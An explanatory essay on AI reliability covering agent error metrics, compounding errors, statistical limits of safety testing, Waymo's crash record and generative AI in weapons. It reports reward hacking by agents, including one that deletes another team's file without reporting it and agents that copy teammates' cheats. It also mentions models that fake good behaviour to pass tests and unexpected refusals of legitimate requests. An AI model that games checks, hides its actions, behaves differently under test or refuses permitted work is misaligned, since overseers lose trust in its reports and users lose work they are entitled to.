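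Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the two agents in the table. Part of the gap in predictability comes from accuracy, because the predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always claimed to be certain of success would score exactly its accuracy. It is more useful to know whether an agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. The agent with 80% accuracy was more confident about a randomly chosen success than a randomly chosen failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, so it couldn't decide well when to abstain.

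Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. But the size of the gap is uncertain. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* that, in an earlier version of their paper, reliability rose half as fast as accuracy on GAIA and one-seventh as fast on τ-bench. In the final version, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Between the two versions, the researchers added newer models and corrected the consistency formula, which had given zero to every task with mixed outcomes. They also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers in a file or online, and that missing software had made every task with an Excel file fail.

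The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability gains also depends on the scale used. Between the two agents in the table, accuracy rises by 63 percentage points and reliability by only 16, but reliability started much closer to its maximum. The remaining shortfall fell by about three-quarters for accuracy and half for reliability, a much smaller difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper* that they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, which is a good reason to look at the shortfall.

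Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. If so, inconsistency is partly a side effect of ability, though developers could still train a model to use one approach consistently.

### Random errors and repeated errors

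An inconsistent model can be easier to correct than one that always makes the same mistake. A scale that always reads 2 kg too high and a scale that reads 2 kg too high or too low at random have the same average squared error, but averaging many readings corrects only the second. Statisticians call the steady part of an error bias and the part that changes between attempts variance, and the average squared error is

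error = bias² + variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used similar formulas to measure how much of language models' error is variance. Their tests covered science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety, and most used at least 30 samples per question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (random error). Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in responses with longer than usual reasoning, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

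Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The share of their error that was random fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. This share can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the random share rises from 25% to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is little comfort for a single irreversible action, which can't be averaged with other attempts. When there is time for several attempts, voting can remove random errors, and the researchers found that combining samples did reduce them.

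### Do errors compound?

Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. In slides from March 2023, under the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", Yann LeCun argued that this problem is built into models that write one token after another. If each step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and none can be corrected, the chance of completing *n* steps without error is *p*ⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, a model would complete 100 steps without error 37% of the time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar point about agents with a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps, saying the result would be "random", according to Fortune (2025). Under the same assumptions, the chance of an error-free run of that length is less than one in a billion trillion.

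The same formula also shows how much small improvements are worth. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of success *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Because a gain of less than one percentage point allows tasks ten times as long, progress could appear to slow on a benchmark of short questions while the length of task a model can complete grows quickly.

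Real errors are not independent, which can make matters worse. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

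To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When they filled it with correct totals, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals they inserted, the further accuracy fell. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but training them to reason before answering did. Qwen3 models that reasoned first were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong.

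Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With it, the longest list that Gemini 2.5 Pro could add correctly at least 80% of the time had 120 numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the errors were independent and uncorrected, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. The task is artificial, but the results show that developers can greatly reduce the error per step without abandoning models that write one token at a time.

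LeCun's other assumption, that errors can't be corrected, is often wrong too. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors. Then only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps without one is 90% instead of 37%. A coding agent can run tests and try again, and Claude was able to write proofs millions of lines long because a program rejected each invalid step. But an agent may be unable to undo some errors, such as sending money to the wrong account.

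The assumption also matters when several systems work in sequence. Kahn describes a study of three medical tools: one that read mammograms with 90% accuracy, one that transcribed a doctor's examination with 85%, and one that made a diagnosis with 97%. The study put the reliability of the whole chain at 74%, the product of the three figures. This figure is right if the errors are independent and any one of them makes the diagnosis wrong. It could be higher if the last tool can recognise a transcription error that contradicts the scan.

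### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model's chance of success falls to a given level. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Most of the tasks involve software. In METR's estimates, GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing a four-minute task in 2023 and an 80% chance of completing a 37-second one. By February 2026, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

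The length of tasks that models can complete with 80% success grew about a hundredfold in three years. This is a large gain in dependability, though the length at 50% success grew about twice as much. METR's estimates for the strongest models are uncertain because, as METR (2026) acknowledges, its tasks include relatively few that the latest models can't do.

The two figures for Opus 4.6 can also be used to test the compounding formula. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the task length at 80% success would be about a third of the length at 50%, or roughly four hours and 40 minutes. The actual figure was less than a quarter of that, so task length alone doesn't explain the failures. Some short tasks must be hard for the model for other reasons, and it must do better on some very long ones than the formula predicts. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in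 older models, which also failed on questions that people didn't find hard.

### Limits that later models passed

Several failures that critics presented as fundamental, such as the inability to plan, have since disappeared or become much smaller. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models can't plan by themselves and should suggest plans for other programs to check. One of the group's tests asks a model for a series of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. A disguised version replaces words such as "stack" with meaningless names, so the model can't rely on familiar examples.

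Earlier models solved fewer than 5% of the disguised problems. Later in 2024, the same group reported that o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. It did this without a planning program, so the improvement came from the model. The gap between the scores still supported the critics' point that the model depended partly on familiar wording. A conventional planner could solve every problem in both versions.

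Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Marcus called a knockout blow, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi and river crossing, and made each puzzle gradually larger. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, even though they had room for more. Critics soon noticed that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

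Sinha and colleagues offer another explanation for the collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models followed the correct plan for many moves before making a mistake, which suggests that they failed in carrying out the plan rather than in finding it. An eight-disc puzzle takes only 255 moves, and GPT-5's 2,176 additions make a general limit of a few hundred steps implausible. But addition is a different task, so this is indirect evidence about the puzzle.

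The clearest success at the Tower of Hanoi came from a voting system outside the model, which Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the 20-disc puzzle. A model that can write and run code can solve the puzzle even more easily, because a few lines of code work for any number of discs. But writing that code doesn't show that the model could carry out the moves itself, which is what Apple's researchers wanted to measure. The code is enough for someone who only needs the puzzle solved, but the model's own ability still matters in tasks with no such program.

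Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models, "not inherent properties of transformers". The same caution applies to the earlier predictions. Each was based on a failure of the best models of the time, which was attributed to something all language models share, and then a model with the same basic design did much better. It is therefore risky to call a limit permanent just because today's models fail a test. But this record doesn't show that every failure will disappear, or that a model that passes a test once will pass it every time.

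### How often agents cheat

An agent can also be undependable because it has learned to satisfy a check without doing the work, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Training can encourage it, since a developer who rewards an agent whenever its code passes a set of tests also rewards it for tampering with the tests.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

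Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8%, the highest, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, cheated much less than Flash, at 18.6% and 8.0%.

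All of these are large language models, so a high rate of cheating can't be inherent to the technology. The differences between models from the same company make it likely that training choices matter a lot. But the tests don't show which choices matter, because the models also differ in size, data and ability.

A model that rarely cheats in one test may cheat more often in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents working in groups. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents' weights did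 not change, so a company that tests an agent only on its own could badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

### Rare failures

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before people can stop worrying about how they fail. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. Their own tests are too small to show whether an agent has done so. They ran 26 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs would pass all 130 about 88% of the time, but one that fails once in a hundred would still pass them all 27% of the time. Repeating the same 26 tasks also doesn't test how an agent handles situations they don't include.

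Errors in tests also limit how precisely researchers can measure dependability. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. If even 1% of a test's answers are wrong, researchers can't use it to distinguish an agent that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 99.9% of the time. Averages also hide how much harm a failure does, because sorting a list badly and deleting a database each count as one failed task. The Princeton group therefore kept its safety score out of the overall average.

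METR's figures show how little can be inferred about rare failures from common ones. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of completing a task of 14 hours 30 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant over time, the model would have a 99% chance of completing a task of about 13 minutes. METR instead fits an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of task length, and extending the curve through its 50% and 80% figures to 99% gives about nine seconds, which is shorter by a factor of almost 90.

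## Whether enough reliability can be demonstrated

Nobody could approve an aircraft on estimates as far apart as the two that METR's figures gave for Claude Opus 4.6. Direct evidence about rare failures is hard to get, and a regulator can have good reason to keep a model out of a safety-critical role if nobody can show that its flaws are rare, even if none of them is inherent.

### The rates that standards require

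Civil aviation has the best-known requirement, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because if a system on each of 1,000 aircraft just meets the requirement, there is still about a 10% chance that it will fail catastrophically on one of them within 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. They also cite a processor for urban trains that is allowed only one failure in a trillion hours.

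Some equipment, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, acts only when something else has gone wrong. For this equipment, engineers specify a probability of failure on demand, the share of emergencies in which it doesn't work. Industrial standards divide these probabilities into four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) uses SILs as an example of an established risk threshold.

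A simple rule gives the amount of testing that each requirement needs. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large *p* could be before such a clean record became implausible. At the usual confidence level of 95%, the limit is the value of *p* that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

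(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate of at most about 1 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials can't show that. The same calculation applies to hours of operation.

| Requirement | Highest failure rate allowed | Failure-free testing needed |
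| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 30 demands |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Aircraft system | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| Urban train processor | 1 in a trillion hours | 3 trillion hours, or about 340 million years |

A single failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. Even if an agent had passed all 130 of the Princeton group's airline runs, the results could not have supported a claim that its failure rate was below 2.3%.

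### Why testing can't supply the aviation figure

Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, a requirement ten times stricter than the figure in the table. If 10,000 copies of a system that just met this requirement ran day and night, the first failure would come after 114 years on average. They noted that test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

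Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

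Engineers also cannot multiply the failure rates of several redundant programs without first ruling out common-cause failure. Butler and Finelli calculate that if two of three programs failed together once in 10 million hours, testers would need more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of observing it.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a tester should believe after a clean record. If the tester began with no idea of the failure rate and the system then ran for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

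*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone who is confident that it will run a million hours without failing must have had most of that confidence before the test began.

### What design evidence adds

For conventional software, that confidence comes from the design. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, aviation's one-in-a-billion figure excluded software faults, and the standard for airborne software covered how to specify, document and check programs but set no failure rate. A later standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* also does not rely on models that predict software reliability, because their results aren't trustworthy. IEC 61508, the main industrial standard, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at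 SIL 4, but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that aviation regulators ask for an extremely low failure rate and then accept evidence that can't establish it. A development method's past success is also weak evidence. If a method has worked on all ten earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it will work on the next is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%.

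*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective, gives design evidence a clearer purpose, which is to support the claim that a program has no faults at all and so will never fail because of its design. Good practice and formal proof can make that more likely, though they are little help in determining whether a program fails once in a million hours or once in a billion. Freedom from faults is plausible for a reactor protection system a few lines long, but not for a language model, whose developers already know that it makes mistakes.

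An inspector also can't trace a model's weights back to requirements, because nobody wrote the weights to meet requirements. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) quotes the safety researchers Eric Marsden and Véronique Steyer, who say the usual assurance techniques don't apply to large neural networks because the networks are opaque, nondeterministic and able to learn from new data. Developers can largely remove the last two obstacles by running the model in a repeatable mode and freezing its weights, but opacity is harder to remove. If a program such as a proof checker checks the model's output before it takes effect, engineers can assess that program using ordinary design evidence.

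### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that AI developers have weakened the thresholds that safety engineers spent decades establishing. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much to accept, and that they justify looser limits by citing a race with China.

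Much of Khlaaf and West's argument is about how AI developers use safety terms. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the case then shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework used the term for a way of setting that level. Other developers proposed to argue that a model would not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the phrase or giving a probability. Khlaaf and West also reject tests of a model's "general" safety. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

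This criticism is strongest where a claim includes no number, such as a promise that a model won't cause a catastrophe, because a tester can't work out how many trials are needed to support it. But Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as a standard, even for a system that takes over a person's work, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, takes the opposing view in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*. He complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that because human surgeons make many mistakes, even a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk.

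Adkins is more convincing when a machine replaces a person and someone can count the injuries under both. A pedestrian has little reason to care whether a crash comes from a familiar human error or an unfamiliar machine one. Comparison with people is much less useful where no person does the job now, or where one fault could affect thousands of copies of a system on the same day, since human errors rarely spread that way.

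### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the strongest challenge to doubts about using learned systems in safety-critical roles. They use neural networks to recognise what is around them, a wrong decision can kill, and a person has no time to check each one.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to driving. US traffic deaths were running at about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet was no deadlier, its owner would have to run it for about 275 million miles (3/1.09 × 100 million) without a death. At the time this seemed out of reach for a test fleet.

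By June 2026, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

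From the first row, we can infer that Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Even with so few Waymo crashes, we can be 95% confident that Waymo's rate is less than a seventh of the human rate.

Deaths alone are harder to assess, because the table combines them with serious injuries, and Kalra and Paddock's figure applies only if there are none. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found no fatal crashes in the reports that companies had to file for their most automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period. By the rule of three, those miles alone are too few to rule out a rate of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the rate for human drivers.

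### Objections to the comparison

Waymo publishes its own results, but Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The judgement is subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The mileage data also still came from Waymo.

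Waymo's advantage also varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives crash rates 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller gap in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

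Another objection is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA considers that standard far too low. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

Empty cars make the comparison of injuries less fair. A car with a human driver always has someone in it who can get hurt, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. This can't explain the whole difference, however, because Waymo also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car is empty.

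The results also apply only to a limited kind of driving. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and the cities it covers get little snow. The results also cover only Waymo, the one company that publishes enough mileage data for a comparison, so other companies would have to show separately that their cars are safe. Teoh and colleagues note that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and that a car from Cruise, another robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes have since closed.

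### Remote staff and new software

Waymo's record depends on more than a neural network, because the company also chooses where and when its cars drive and employs people who help them remotely. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and a number of Waymo cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. According to Carchidi, so many cars got into difficulty at once that the remote staff appear to have been overwhelmed, and Waymo suspended its service for the day. Crash rates per mile barely reflect such an event, although a stopped car can block an ambulance.

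The software also changes. CBT News mentions "a string of recent recalls" of Waymo's vehicles, and recalling a driverless car can mean new software for the whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a faulty repair can make a system worse by any amount, so a tester can't simply credit the new version with the old one's record of running without failure. Waymo's 271 million miles cover many versions.

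How much this matters depends on what one is trying to show. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or about 17 million a month. At that pace, a single version would need 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably change the software long before then. But human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 5 million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a new version was better, and the fleet drives that far in less than a month. For injuries of any kind, two million miles would usually be enough, which takes about four days.

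Waymo can thus check each new version for the more common kinds of harm soon after release. To draw conclusions about deaths, it has to assume that they fall roughly in proportion to injuries. That is reasonable for ordinary crashes, but less so for a rare fault that causes no harm until it kills someone. These checks also happen only once the cars are on the road, and Waymo says that its crash data don't determine whether a version is "safe enough", which it decides before release with a safety case.

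The cars' success doesn't contradict Butler and Finelli, because human driving is a much easier standard to meet than aviation's. At an average speed of 20 miles an hour, human drivers' rate of one death in 92 million miles is one in about 4.6 million hours, roughly 200 times the rate allowed for a single aviation system. At the same speed, Waymo's whole record is about 14 million hours, less than half a percent of the three billion needed to demonstrate aviation's rate.

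### What carries over to general-purpose models

Waymo could demonstrate its safety because its cars do one job, everyone agrees on what a crash is, the law requires companies to report crashes, and its cars can be compared with human drivers. A language model in a narrow role can have most of these advantages. For example, an ambulance service might want a model to identify calls that need an immediate response. If the model got all 3,000 calls right in a representative sample of past calls, the service could claim an error rate of at most about 1 in 1,000.

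Such a test could also be quick. Butler and Finelli's estimate of more than a million years of testing is for systems like flight controls, which respond to new inputs ten times a second. They calculated that a system that receives one input a day could meet the same requirement with 1.3 years of testing, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Many uses of language models are closer to the slower system, and developers can run thousands of copies at once.

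The difficulty is establishing which of the 3,000 calls really were urgent. As with the faulty airline tasks, wrong labels limit what the test can show. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about simulated testing in 2011, arguing that faster computers had made long tests practical, so the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that checked its results could be trusted. The test calls must also resemble future ones.

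Nobody can draw up a representative sample of the questions put to a chatbot that answers anything, because nobody knows what people will use it for next month. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) advised that a claim of dependability must be explicit, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. A supplier could still measure the average error rate over last month's conversations, but could infer very little from it about the few in which someone's life depended on the answer.

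Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Safety Paradox*, a review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, question whether reliable assurance of general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure is possible. One of their reasons is that some models can fake good behaviour to pass a test. This would undermine the rule of three, which assumes that a system behaves the same way in the test as in use. Unlike an ordinary component, a model may recognise the test and behave differently in it, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't help.

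Updates are also a bigger problem for these models than for Waymo. When a supplier retrains a model to fix one fault, any of its other behaviour may change. Waymo's fleet drives 17 million miles a month, which helps it detect such changes, while a customer with a small test set has much less evidence to go on. The customer can keep using the tested version if the supplier still offers it, but then goes without the improvements.

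Standards bodies have begun to write these conditions down. In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. The guidance applies only to models that stop learning before approval. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report from the same year, sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to them, can do so with additional methods, or can't do so at all. A small network that recognises runways from a fixed camera might fit the middle group, but a general-purpose model that may receive any question would be hard to place outside the last.

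## What each view implies for weapons, medicine and other safety-critical uses

General-purpose models don't fit existing safety standards well, but companies and governments already use them, or plan to, in work where an error can kill. The three views suggest different rules for such work, and how well each rule works depends on the job. People who think the flaws are built in will want to keep these models out of any role where a falsehood could be fatal. People who blame the way models are trained and scored can accept a model once it reliably declines the cases it would get wrong. People who rely on the surrounding system can accept a flawed model if that system stops its errors before they cause harm.

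### A proposed ban in weapons

In the NeurIPS 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings argues that governments should not let generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound) "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon". She considers it unready for use in weapons even to assist a person, and she would also keep it out of other safety-critical systems.

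Her argument starts from the belief that nobody can eradicate hallucination. Nobody can yet predict when it will happen either, although prediction would be enough to work around it. If engineers knew, for example, that shadows in tunnels tended to make a car's vision system detect nonexistent objects, they could fit brighter headlights.

War makes the problem worse because so much is uncertain. A drone might label a truck as a tank with high confidence. That mistake hardly matters on a reconnaissance flight, but it could kill the driver if the drone is armed. Some decisions require much more than recognising an object. In 1991 the United States bombed an Iraqi plant that it said was a biological weapons facility, though a sign in English identified it as a baby milk factory. People still argue about whether it was a legitimate target. Whoever chose it had to consider what the plant had made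 before, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and whether the sign was a trick.

Cummings agrees with the critics that the flaw is permanent, but she would lift her ban once developers can reliably predict hallucinations and have realistic places to test their systems. A weapon that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could hold fire or refer the decision to a person. The Princeton group's tests showed that current agents are poor at detecting their likely errors.

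She also states the best argument against her own proposal, which is that developers discover many failures only by using a system in the real world. Self-driving cars sometimes brake hard for an object that isn't there, and the car behind hits them. By her account, such false detections have caused twice as many crashes as missed objects have, yet nobody knew how common they were until the cars were on the road. A weapon tested only in simulation might therefore never become dependable. In response, she proposes building physical test ranges and funding a national research programme on predicting hallucinations. Test ranges would help with accidental failures but would be less useful against an enemy, who will look for tricks the testers didn't think of.

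Much of her evidence about what these models can do concerns GPT-4, which she chose because it was the most recent model with many published studies. She cites research in which it planned successfully in about 12% of attempts and found a route through a grid in about 10%. These figures are weak evidence about current models, since OpenAI's o1-preview already planned far better in 2024 and Google's Carbon now gets few factual questions wrong. Her argument about prediction still holds, because a commander can't tell from a low average error rate which target the model has got wrong.

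She also writes that the US Defense Department insists on a human in the loop when a weapon contains AI. The actual rule is looser, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can meet that requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate alone. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the department was using any frontier model in such a weapon.

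### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The reliability of language models in weapons became a political question in early 2026. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025 and was using Claude for work including intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, but the company refused.

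Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department). He objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle, but to autonomous weapons mainly because today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable.

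Amodei treats the flaw as a property of current technology, while Cummings thinks it will never go away entirely. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons and is willing to supply Claude for planning operations. Cummings thinks generative AI isn't ready to influence the use of a weapon at all, because the people who receive its output may have no time to question it.

Amodei didn't say how often Claude makes errors or what error rate would be acceptable, so nobody can say how far the models fall short or when his objection would no longer apply. Still, he risked a large contract by criticising his own product, which makes him more believable than a rival would be, although Anthropic also benefits commercially from a reputation for caution.

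The government argued mostly about who should decide. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" in the February meeting but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the official justification, also worried about reliability, fearing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

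The court found no basis for that fear. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read what users ask it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon tests it before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Judges on a federal appeals court in Washington took the worry more seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. In response to the point that Anthropic can't access an installed model, the majority said that the Pentagon can't use the same version forever and that Anthropic shapes each new one in training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude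 Supply Label* (2026).

An unexpected refusal is a kind of abstention, and it can do harm. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. A system that declines to fire in a planned attack on a building usually only delays the attack, but one that declines in missile defence lets the missile through. Anthropic's worry about wrong targets and the Pentagon's worry about refusals are both reasonable, and a specification for a military model would need a limit on each.

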